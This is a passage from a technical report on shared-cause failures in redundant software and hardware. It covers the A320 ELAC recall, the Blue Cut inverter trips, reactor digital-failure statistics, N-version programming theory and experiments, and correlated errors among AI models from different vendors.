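The remedy shows that Airbus thought the software version mattered. EASA (2025), the European aviation safety regulator, classed ELACs with version L104 as affected and those with version L103+ as serviceable. For most aircraft this meant going back to the previous version. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) required airlines to fix both ELACs on each affected aircraft, since the backup had the same weakness. Industry sources told Reuters that the recall covered some 6,000 jets, more than half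 of the A320 fleet (*Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident*, 2025).

This case is weaker evidence of joint failure than the British one. Only one computer on one aircraft is known to have malfunctioned, and the autopilot recovered control. In a later directive, EASA (2026) still described the malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The trigger also differs. Both machines at NATS received the same flight plan and were bound to respond the same way, whereas radiation strikes at random and so will seldom corrupt two computers in the same aircraft at once. A solar storm, however, raises the risk for every aircraft in the air.

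Redundancy did not prevent the injuries, however. According to the French notice, the dip probably occurred during a switchover between ELACs, while the backup arrangement was operating. If this preliminary judgement is correct, engineers need to examine how control passes from one computer to the other, as well as the computers themselves.

Regulators acted on the worst case, in which the elevator would move hard enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to correct each affected aircraft before its next normal flight, though they could make up to three trips without passengers to reach a workshop. AeroMorning put the work at about three hours per aircraft. *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, from ch-aviation, reported that older aircraft needed new hardware and that the deadline was 30 November, two days after the announcement. The Nation's *Airbus Confirms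 A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* soon reported that most of the work was done. The work went quickly because an earlier version of the software was available and the regulator already accepted it as safe.

### Solar inverters and the Blue Cut fire of 2016

Solar panels produce direct current. Inverters convert it to alternating current in step with the grid, which in North America alternates 60 times a second. To protect themselves and the grid, inverters disconnect when they measure a voltage or frequency too far from normal.

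On 16 August 2016 the Blue Cut wildfire reached a group of transmission lines in the Cajon Pass in southern California and caused repeated short circuits. After one of them, at 11:45, the grid lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power. In June 2017 NERC, the grid reliability body that had investigated the 2003 blackout, and its western regional counterpart reported that the solar plants had stopped by themselves and that the short circuit had not cut any of them off from the grid.

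About 700 megawatts of output was lost because inverters measured the grid's frequency incorrectly. A short circuit briefly distorts the smooth wave of the alternating current. The inverters calculated the frequency from a very short stretch of this distorted wave, got a figure below their limit of 57 hertz, and disconnected at once. The grid's real frequency never fell below about 59.87 hertz. Most of the other lost output came from inverters that had measured the low voltage correctly and paused, as they were set to do.

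Having many solar plants protects a grid against the loss of any one of them, but these plants measured frequency in the same way and used the same limit, and the disturbance reached them all within a fraction of a second. Grid operators could see the output drop immediately, but investigators discovered the false frequency reading only when they examined how the inverters had responded. Much of the power returned within about five minutes, as the inverters restarted automatically.

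The correction made the inverters wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency, which gives a distorted wave ample time to settle. It seems to have worked. When another Californian fire, Canyon 2, caused short circuits in October 2017, the grid lost about 900 megawatts of solar power, but NERC found no false frequency readings. The inverters had instead paused because of low voltage or disconnected because of brief high voltage. Near Odessa, Texas, grid faults led to the loss of about 1,100 megawatts of solar output in May 2021 and about 1,700 in June 2022, again through several kinds of protection and control settings.

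Owners had thus removed one shared flaw but remained exposed to others. For years NERC relied mainly on alerts and guidelines. In May 2025 it issued an alert at its highest level, telling owners to take specific actions on the performance and modelling of inverter-based plants. Two months later, nine years after the fire, the federal energy regulator approved a mandatory standard, PRC-029-1, that sets out the voltages and frequencies at which these plants must stay connected.

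### Digital failures at American reactors

American nuclear plants must send the NRC a licensee event report about certain failures, safety-system malfunctions and human errors. Liu and colleagues searched the 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023 for words such as "software" and "microprocessor", then read the 206 that matched. They confirmed 43 events that involved digital instrumentation and control. Hardware was at fault in 23 and software in 20. The software category includes wrong settings and configurations as well as errors in the program.

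These failures caused 19 unexpected reactor trips, or sudden shutdowns, about 5.6 per cent of all such trips in the period. A trip usually means that the protection worked. The systems most often involved included the digital controls for the turbine and for the water supply to the steam generators or reactor. When one of these controls fails, the plant may drift out of its normal range, and the protection system then shuts it down. The reactor protection system itself was also among the most frequently affected, so the 43 events were not confined to less important equipment.

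Digital events made up 1.37 per cent of all reports in 2016 and 5.56 per cent in 2023. The increase may reflect the spread of digital equipment, but there were only five or six digital events a year on average, so two or three more in one year change the percentage noticeably. The yearly number of digital events also went up and down.

An older count is more useful for common-cause failure. Brookhaven National Laboratory, another US government laboratory, reviewed 618 reports from 2005 to 2015 and found 97 relevant digital events. It classed 18 of them, nearly one in five, as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. A potential failure can include a flaw that engineers found in several redundant channels before it had disabled them all. Liu and colleagues cite the Brookhaven work but give no matching figure for their own 43 events, so it is unclear whether the share has risen or fallen.

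### Why the counts do not give failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Those opportunities are hours of operation for equipment that runs continuously, and demands (occasions when it has to act) for a standby system. The NRC reports include some of the failures but not the hours or demands needed to calculate a rate.

Suppose all 20 software events came from one kind of controller. If American plants had 1,000 of these controllers in service for the full eight years, the rate would be one event in 400 controller-years. With 10,000 controllers, it would be one in 4,000. We can't tell which rate is right from the event reports, because they do not consistently record how many such devices there are or how often each has had to act. The industry's own database has the same gap. It also contains many events of unknown cause, so an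 analyst cannot separate failures caused by wear from those caused by design flaws that every copy shares.

The count of failures is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues warn that a keyword search misses reports that use other words, and that borderline cases depended on the reader's judgement. They did not report how often two readers agreed.

About 100 American reactors were operating during the 11 years Brookhaven studied, so the 18 potential or confirmed common-cause failures amount to a crude fleet-wide rate of roughly one per 60 reactor-years. This rate covers reported events of all kinds and is not the chance that a particular protection system will fail when a plant needs it. Using it in a risk assessment for a new digital system would treat old and new devices with widely different duties as one product.

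### How common are shared software faults?

The four incidents don't show how often shared faults cause failures, because they are well known for being large. A shared defect rarely leads to a public inquiry when it strands only a few dozen people or when a backup running different software keeps the service going. There is also no count of the duplicated systems that have run the same software for years without trouble. Microsoft called significant incidents like CrowdStrike's "infrequent", which is plausible, but it gave no number and had an interest in reassuring its customers.

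A long record without failures is weak evidence that software is sound, as GE Energy's record in Ohio also showed. NATS pointed out that its system had successfully processed more than 15 million flight plans. Some of those presumably went through the 2018 version, which had a check that would have prevented the failure, so they are no evidence about the version that failed. CrowdStrike had released four earlier rules of the same type without incident, but all four had a wildcard in the field that later caused the crash. In both cases, the successful operations had never triggered the defect.

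The nuclear figures are less skewed toward famous cases, because plants have to report events whether or not the public notices. They still leave out events below the reporting threshold. They also suggest that software design is not the main problem in safety-related systems. According to Liu and colleagues, the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, studied digital common-cause failures in 2008 and 2014. It found that hardware failures, human errors and faulty procedures affected safety-related systems more often, while hardware and software design flaws were more prominent in other systems.

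The difference may arise because safety software is usually simpler and goes through stricter checks, and so contains fewer defects. But its defects may just be exposed less often, because a protection system spends most of its life waiting, and unusual combinations of inputs have fewer chances to occur than in a controller that adjusts the water supply all day. The counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The institute's studies are also more than ten years old, and the standard American reliability figures are still based largely on analogue protection equipment.

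Even so, the finding should influence where engineers look for shared faults. If a technician follows the same wrong calibration procedure on four sensors, all four will give operators wrong readings, and using four different programs will not prevent it. Other reviews that Liu and colleagues cite had similar findings. A 2019 European study found recurring problems with configuration management, digital communications and "smart" devices, which are instruments that contain their own software. A 1994 NRC review attributed a large part of the computer failures it examined to software and to the way people and machines exchanged information.

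On this evidence, shared digital faults in nuclear plants are uncommon but do occur, and Brookhaven's count is too high for an analyst to set their probability at zero. The count does not support a specific failure rate for a particular pair of identical safety computers, such as one joint failure in a thousand demands or one in a million.

### The four incidents compared

| Incident | What was shared | Trigger | Why redundancy did not help | How people noticed | Recovery |
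|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK flight plans, August 2023 | The same program on the main and backup machines | One valid flight plan with two places called DVL | The backup received the same plan and stopped too | The system stopped and raised an alarm, but the cause took over four hours to find | Nearly 6 hours for the system, 9½ hours until restrictions ended, and several days for some travellers |
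| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | The same sensor and rule file on 8.5 million Windows devices | A rule that required a value the sensor did not supply | Connected Windows standbys with the same sensor received the file as well | Machines crashed, and the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes | Hours for many machines; about 99 per cent of sensors online after 10 days |
| Airbus A320, November 2025 | Software version L104 on both ELACs, in about 6,000 aircraft | Probably corrupted data, which Airbus linked to solar radiation | The second ELAC had the same weakness, and the dip probably came during a switchover | The nose dipped and 22 people were hurt; the recall followed four weeks later | Seconds in flight; about 3 hours per aircraft for the software change, longer for new hardware |
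| Blue Cut fire, August 2016 | The same method of measuring frequency and the same limit, at many solar plants | A short circuit that distorted the current for a moment | The disturbance reached all the plants almost at once | Output fell by nearly 1,200 megawatts; the investigation later found the false readings | About 5 minutes for much of the output; 9 years until regulators approved a mandatory standard |

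## Estimating how often redundant software fails together

Event reports from American reactors confirm that shared digital faults happen, but analysts can't work out from them how often two particular safety computers will fail together. Risk assessments require an estimate, so analysts calculate one from a model. The result can vary a thousandfold, depending on how much they assume the two computers share.

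### The beta-factor model

The simplest common-cause model in regular use needs only two numbers. One is the probability *p* that a single channel fails when the plant calls on it. The other is the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that also take out its redundant partners. For two channels:

P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

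Suppose each channel fails on one demand in a thousand, like the two pumps in the earlier example. If β is zero, the formula gives one joint failure in a million demands, as before. If β is 0.05, the pair fails on about 51 demands in a million, 50 from shared causes and fewer than one from coincidence. Two copies of one program whose failures all come from its defects have a β of 1, so the pair is no more reliable than a single channel.

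| Channels | All fail, β = 0 | All fail, β = 0.05 | All fail, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | about 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a small β limits how far redundancy can reduce the chance that every channel fails together. Once a system has two channels, adding a third or fourth reduces only the chance that they all fail independently at the same time, which was already small. To get below 1 in 20,000, the engineer has to reduce what the channels share or make each channel more reliable.

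For hardware, analysts estimate such shares from records of past failures. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment via Advanced Simulation-Informed, Socio-Technical, and AI-Driven Approaches* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) gives the current American figure for a pair of emergency diesel generators as 0.0138. This is an alpha factor, which is similar to beta and measures the share of failure events in which both generators fail. The team also simulated one mechanism, a fatigue crack in an oil coupling, and got about 0.0023. The largest source of uncertainty was the chance that technicians had repaired the coupling badly. The same maintenance programme usually covers both generators, so a poor repair method can weaken both.

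The team warns that the records behind the standard figures are sparse and slow to reflect digital upgrades. Software has even fewer usable records. To estimate β for two different programs, an analyst needs some idea of why they would fail on the same input.

### Why separately written programs fail together

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority's answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that its cost mostly limited it to safety-critical work, though cheap code from language models has revived experiments with it. Early supporters of the technique hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes.

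Eckhardt and Lee (1985), two NASA researchers, explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why separating the teams is not enough. They considered all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification and defined θ(*x*) as the proportion that would fail on input *x*. Almost no programs fail on easy inputs, but other inputs involve an awkward boundary or a rare combination that many programmers get wrong.

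For any one input, two versions picked at random both fail with probability θ(*x*)², because the teams worked separately. Averaging this over all the inputs that occur in service gives:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the probability that two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, and it can't be negative. So on average, separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts, unless every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, but nobody can count on that in advance.

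As an example, let 1 per cent of inputs be hard, with θ = 0.1, and let every version handle the rest correctly:

- One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- Two independent versions would both fail with probability 0.001² = 0.000001.
- Two separately written versions both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001.

The pair fails together on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times the rate expected if the versions failed independently. This is because the first version fails only on hard inputs, and on those the second version has a one-in-ten chance of failing too. An analyst using the simpler model would have to give this pair a β of about 0.1, even though the teams shared no code and never met.

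Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, the share of versions that fail on a given input, so they tried several plausible patterns. In one, the average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than a tenth of versions to fail. Majority voting among five versions then cut the failure probability about a hundredfold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting the probability below one in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures.

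Majority voting can even make failure more likely, on inputs that most programmers would get wrong. If 60 per cent of programmers would get a certain input wrong, a single version fails on it 60 per cent of the time, but a majority of three fails about 65 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as the designer adds versions. Eckhardt and Lee considered such an extreme case highly unlikely.

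### Making the programs differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same stock of habits and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the teams to use different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

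The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under method A also tend to be hard under method B. It is zero if difficulty under one method is unrelated to difficulty under the other, and negative if inputs that are hard under one tend to be easy under the other. Littlewood and Miller showed that using diverse methods can reduce the chance of several versions failing together.

In the worked example, suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard for each method, again with θ = 0.1. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, both versions fail on one demand in 10,000, as before. If only half of the hard inputs coincide, the figure is one in 20,000. If the patterns are unrelated, it falls to one in a million, the same as if the versions failed independently. If no input is hard for both methods, the versions never fail together.

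So an engineer gains more by giving the teams different methods than by just keeping them apart, provided the methods have different weak points. Having the teams use different programming languages may not achieve this if the hard part of the problem is geometry. Engineers also can't use the formula to calculate how often a real pair of programs will fail together, because nobody knows θ for every input. To measure it, a company would need to commission dozens of programs and run them all on realistic demands, but it can usually afford only one or two.

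Testing also makes joint failures harder to estimate, because debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Popov and Littlewood examined this effect in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. If two teams use the same test cases, both programs can keep the faults those cases miss. CrowdStrike's tests always had a wildcard in field 21, so they would also have passed a second program that mishandled a specific value there.

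### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Researchers had doubted for some years that separately written programs fail independently before anyone tested this in a rigorous experiment. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could use any reference book but were not allowed to discuss the work with each other.

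The programmers received 15 sample cases for debugging. Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated cases to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. The cases represented unusual events, and they estimated that a million of these might correspond to about 20 years of operation.

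Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of cases. On average, a program failed on about 7 cases in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, ten times as many. At least three programs failed in 704 of these cases, and eight failed in two of them.

Some pairs failed together much more often than average. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and each time the same program, written by a student across the country in Irvine, failed too. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall, so chance would have produced perhaps one joint failure at most.

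The faults were often mathematical mistakes. Several students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which can be either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but provided for only one of the two. Roughly half of the faults affected two or more programs. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

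Diversity still reduced failures. In figures that Knight and Leveson published later, groups of three programs with majority voting failed on about 4 cases in 100,000, between 15 and 20 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program.

The experiment may also underestimate how often redundant programs fail together in industry, where teams may all be given the same wrong instruction. An earlier project had already found and removed ambiguities in the experiment's specification, so nearly all the shared mistakes were made by students who had correct instructions.

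### The dispute over the result

The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading supporter of N-version programming, and his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting the work. The reply quotes the critics at length, but Knight and Leveson chose the quotations.

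Avizienis argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process" rather than the disciplined method developed at UCLA, which he said would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They responded that they had followed his published description, and that their programs, written by students like those at UCLA, failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

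Another former student, Mark Joseph, objected that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that nobody should certify an aircraft that way. But the students had already tested their own programs, and a longer acceptance test might have removed the faults the experiment was meant to study. They also cited a later comparison of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. The people who write tests may overlook the same cases as those who write programs.

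The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson pointed out that UCLA's document was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less room to differ.

The most substantial disagreement was about what to count. In UCLA's experiment with six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical. Avizienis and his colleague Michael Lyu presented this as a different result. But two programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes, and a voter compares only their outputs. Testing independence therefore requires counting joint failures, and Knight and Leveson found no such count in the UCLA papers.

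NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* supported the critics better than any of these arguments. Its programmers wrote 20 versions at four universities using a method close to UCLA's, and John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. Knight and Leveson report that this study also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. But the average version failed on 6 cases in 1,000, while groups of three failed on 2 in 10,000, about one-thirtieth as often.

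Knight and Leveson therefore had the stronger argument on independence. Their critics were right that 27 short student programs can't show how often redundant software in a reactor protection system would fail together, but Knight and Leveson had said so in their original paper. They objected to calculations that multiply failure probabilities as if the programs failed independently, but they never concluded that diversity is useless.

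Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond student programmers. Knight and Leveson's original paper cites a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that in 1990 the mathematics programs Macsyma, Maple, Mathematica and Reduce gave the same incorrect results, although different companies had developed them in different programming languages.

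### How nuclear risk assessments choose a number

Most analysts assume that a software failure disables everything that runs the software. They look for a defensible upper limit on how often that happens instead of trying to estimate θ.

Rolland and Schneider (2022), in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, describe a trial of this approach with Southern Nuclear. The trial modeled a digital sequencer, which starts the emergency diesel generator and reconnects safety equipment in stages when a plant loses outside power. Although each train had three processing units that voted on the output, the analysts represented all software failures by one event that disabled the whole system, which is equivalent to setting β to 1.

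They based the probability of that event on the software's safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 in the international standard IEC 61508. Higher grades require a stricter development process. For level 4, the standard sets a target of less than one failure in 10,000 demands. This target describes what the developers were supposed to achieve, and an analyst can use it without anyone having observed 10,000 demands.

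For shared hardware failures, Rolland and Schneider took a beta factor from the same standard. They found it too pessimistic for a system with many redundant parts, because in the beta-factor model a shared cause disables all of them. They proposed trying a "shock model", in which a shared event may disable only some of the parts. In the trial, most of the sequencer's contribution to the risk of core damage came from shared hardware failures, shared software failures, and one unit that processed the voting.

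Both authors were from Westinghouse and the plant owners' group that paid for the work, and they believed the software figure was too high as well. They may be right, but they had no failure count to prove it. The records can even list software failures as hardware failures. A technician who replaces a card may have to restart the system, and if the restart fixed the problem, the record will still list the card as the cause.

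Shorthill and colleagues, most of them at Idaho National Laboratory, also call the usual level 4 estimates overly conservative, and have developed a method that takes defences into account. The analyst first lists groups of components that could fail together because they share an input, a function or a design. This is hard because the number of possible groups grows quickly. One shared input, two functions and two designs give nine groups, and a third design raises the number to 21.

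The analyst then grades each group from A (weak) to E (strong) on seven matters: similarity of inputs, the designers' understanding, analysis and feedback, the human-machine interface, safety culture and training, control, and testing. Each grade carries a number of points. The total, divided by 100,000, is the share of the group's failures that disable all its members, so it does the same job as β:

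| Grades | Share of failures that disable the whole group |
|---|---|
| A on all seven | 0.76 |
| C on all seven | 0.024 |
| E on all seven | 0.00076 |
| A for similarity of inputs, E on the other six | 0.24 |

The last row agrees with the theory. If redundant channels receive much the same input, an input that triggers a shared defect in one will probably trigger it in the others, however well the developers did everything else.

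The scores also depend heavily on judgement. Two analysts who differ by a single grade on every item will get estimates that differ more than fivefold. Shorthill and colleagues still plan to refine the scoring. For now, it is probably most useful for comparing two versions of a design, because the same analyst can grade both in the same way and see which defence matters most.

### Why design analysis cannot predict the likelihood

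Engineers can often predict how a mechanical part will wear. For a bearing, they know the load and the properties of the steel, and can run a sample of bearings until they fail. They have no comparable information about a latent software defect. To calculate from the design how much the defect adds to the failure rate, they would need to know which defect remains in the program and how often its trigger will occur, but if they knew which defect it was, they would remove it.

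*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes the chance that a program fails as, in principle, the sum of the probabilities of all the demands it handles wrongly. Nobody has a complete list of those demands for a real program. The program always fails on the same demands, but its failure can still be given a probability because nobody knows which demands the plant will make.

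The remaining option is to test the finished program on realistic demands and count the failures. This works for moderate targets. If a program handles *n* randomly chosen demands without a failure, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure probability is below roughly 3/*n*. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands with this confidence therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing one below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The independence assumption gives a rate of one in a million for a pair of ordinary channels, and the pair would have to pass about 3 million tests to support that figure.

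Aircraft designers face a much harder target. Regulators usually interpret the rule for catastrophic failures to mean fewer than one per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, a single computer would need to run for more than 300,000 years without failing to demonstrate this. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level. They added that experiments at this level also can't justify the assumption that different versions fail independently, so using two programs doesn't avoid the problem.

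The British regulator dealt with the difficulty by accepting a more modest claim for the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B reactor. The target had been one failure in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the regulator accepted one in 1,000 after a later study showed that the plant's overall risk would still be tolerable.

Since 1993 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has classed shared digital failures as beyond the design basis, meaning too unlikely for the plant's standard safety analysis to cover in full. Applicants still have to consider what would happen if one occurred, but they may use realistic rather than worst-case assumptions about the rest of the plant. Because this analysis starts by assuming the failure has happened, the reviewer does not need an estimate of its probability.

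In May 2023, however, the agency's commissioners approved a wider use of risk assessment in these decisions. Applicants may now use it to argue that a plant does not need a separate automatic backup, which gives them a reason to produce a low estimate of joint failure. The NRC staff seem aware of this danger. In their guidance, they mention an older method for scoring how diverse two systems are, but warn that nobody has benchmarked it and that it must not be the only justification for a design. Reviewers should treat the Idaho scores with the same caution until someone has compared them with a record of joint failures.

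### From one plant to fifty

A risk assessment normally covers one plant, so even an accurate one can leave out what happens if many other plants run the same software.

Imagine 50 plants, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years on average. This is true whether the plants fail independently or one shared fault stops them all, but the pattern of failures is very different:

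| | Plants fail independently | One shared fault stops all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 60.5% | 99% |
| Chance that three or more plants fail in a year | 1.4% | 1% |
| Chance that five or more plants fail in a year | less than 0.02% | 1% |
| Chance of 20 years with no failures | about 1 in 23,000 | 82% |

Suppose the region keeps enough spare capacity to replace two plants, and that every failed plant stays out of service for the rest of the year. A shortage is about equally likely with either fleet. If one occurs, the region will usually be one plant short with the independent fleet. With the other fleet it will be 48 short, and no neighbour is likely to have that much power to spare.

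The last row of the table shows why a good record is weaker evidence of reliability when plants share a fault. Twenty years without a failure would be extremely unlikely in the independent fleet, and would suggest that the plants are much better than the 1 per cent estimate. In the fleet with a shared fault, it is the most likely outcome. Fifty plants running for 20 years provide 1,000 plant-years of evidence if they are independent, but only about 20 if they all depend on the same software and meet the same triggers.

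Real fleets lie between these extremes. If only 5 per cent of each plant's failure chance comes from a fault that stops them all, the whole fleet fails about once in 2,000 years. Independent failures would stop five or more plants in the same year only about once in 7,000 years. Even a small chance of a shared fault can therefore account for most of the risk of losing five or more plants in one year.

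A shared defect can cause plants to fail at different times. A race condition like the one in Ohio might stop one plant in March and another in October, which would give the other owners time to install a correction. The worst outcome, in which all the plants fail at once, requires a trigger that reaches them all together, such as a faulty update, a particular date, or a disturbance on the grid that connects them. An analyst estimating the risk to a fleet therefore has to consider both how many plants run the software and what could trigger the defect in all of them at once.

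## Testing whether AI models from different vendors make the same errors

Knight and Leveson had to commission 27 programs to show that separately written software fails together. Researchers comparing AI models already have data, because hundreds of models have answered the same published questions. They have found that models from different companies have correlated errors, meaning that the models are wrong on the same questions more often than they would be by chance. But an engineer can't use these comparisons to determine how often two particular products will misjudge the same report at a particular plant, and has to test that pair instead.

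### How separately built models come to share a blind spot

Suppose a plant uses an AI classifier to mark technicians' reports of equipment defects as urgent or routine. Some reports describe a relay that chattered for a few seconds and then stopped. Reviewers used to mark these reports routine because the relay was working normally by the time anyone inspected it, but some of the relays later failed when the plant needed them. A classifier trained on the reviewers' past labels will probably mark similar reports routine too.

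The plant now buys a second classifier from another vendor. It could have the same blind spot for any of four reasons:

- Both vendors trained on the same industry records, with the same gradings.
- Both built their products on one foundation model, which already treated faults that clear themselves as minor.
- One vendor trained its model partly on the other model's answers, a common way to make a cheaper model, and copied the mistake with them.
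- Both vendors adjusted their products until they scored well on the same published benchmark, which contained no chattering relays.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to write and test software, gives much the same reasons for treating different vendor names as weak evidence of independence. The first is hard to avoid even for companies that never deal with each other, because developers train large language models on substantially overlapping collections of internet text (*RAL2M*, 2026).

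In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) named the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that if deployed systems share components such as training data or models, more people will be failed by all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) had already analysed what happens when many organisations use one algorithm, and Bommasani and colleagues extended this to different systems built from shared components. They divided the observed rate at which all the systems fail together by the product of their separate failure rates. Independent failures would give a ratio of 1.

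Their experiments supported the hypothesis for training data. They trained models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Some groups of models learned from the same records, others from separate records drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally, but not always, raised the ratio. The models' individual error rates were nearly the same either way, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

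The results for foundation models were mixed. The team built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some based on the image model CLIP and others trained from scratch. To the team's surprise, the classifiers trained from scratch failed together most. The team suggests that these classifiers had learned the quirks of one collection of photographs, whereas CLIP had learned from far more varied images. Among the CLIP classifiers, those that only added a final layer to the unchanged model failed together more than those that retrained the whole model.

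If the same holds for defect reports, two classifiers built from scratch on one industry's records could be more likely to make the same errors than two built on a foundation model. An engineer who learns that both vendors use the same model should also ask how much each has changed it. This extrapolates from the team's models, which did different tasks and were not backups for each other.

### What one set of records allows

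Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with one dataset can produce several accurate models that seldom all fail on the same case. Their answer depends on why the models fail.

Training a model often involves random choices. If only some of those choices lead the model to get a case wrong, retraining it with new ones may correct the error. Cohen and colleagues prove that for one class of learning methods, the chance that every model gets such a case wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of models trained. But if the data contain no example of a rare kind of case, retraining on the same data does not help, so the developer needs more data.

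Suppose one in 1,000 of the plant's defect reports describes a chattering relay. A random set of 1,000 reports then has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such report. The developer needs about 4,600 reports to bring that chance below 1 per cent.

That calculation assumes the labels are correct. In the defect-report example, the relays are in the records but have the wrong grade. Collecting more reports graded by the same reviewers would only reinforce the error, and giving each vendor a separate half of the archive would pass the same bias to both. Someone has to correct the grades before either step can help.

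### Measurements across vendors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The first had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and the second had 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, the team took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer. On average, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random, and 60 per cent on the second, compared with 33 per cent at random.

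After the team controlled for accuracy and other characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than two from different companies, but only by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found a similarly small difference among 15 newer models from nine providers. It measured error correlation, which is 0 when two models' errors are unrelated and 1 when the models always fail on the same questions. On a mixed set of fairly easy questions, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder set, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

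The more accurate the models were, the more similar their errors were, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with another measure. A plant that buys the two best products may therefore get a pair with unusually similar errors. The questions may explain part of this similarity, because some wrong answers are nearly right and good models are more likely to choose those. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

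In one of the pairs tested, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two. Agreement this close doesn't prove a common origin, but it is a good reason to ask both vendors whether the models share one.

Models might err together only because some questions are hard or badly worded, the mechanism in Eckhardt and Lee's model. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to allow for this. They ran 38 models five times on each question in ten benchmarks. For every pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and subtracted the agreement that this alone would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and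 1 is the maximum, the remaining agreement averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for those whose writing differed most.

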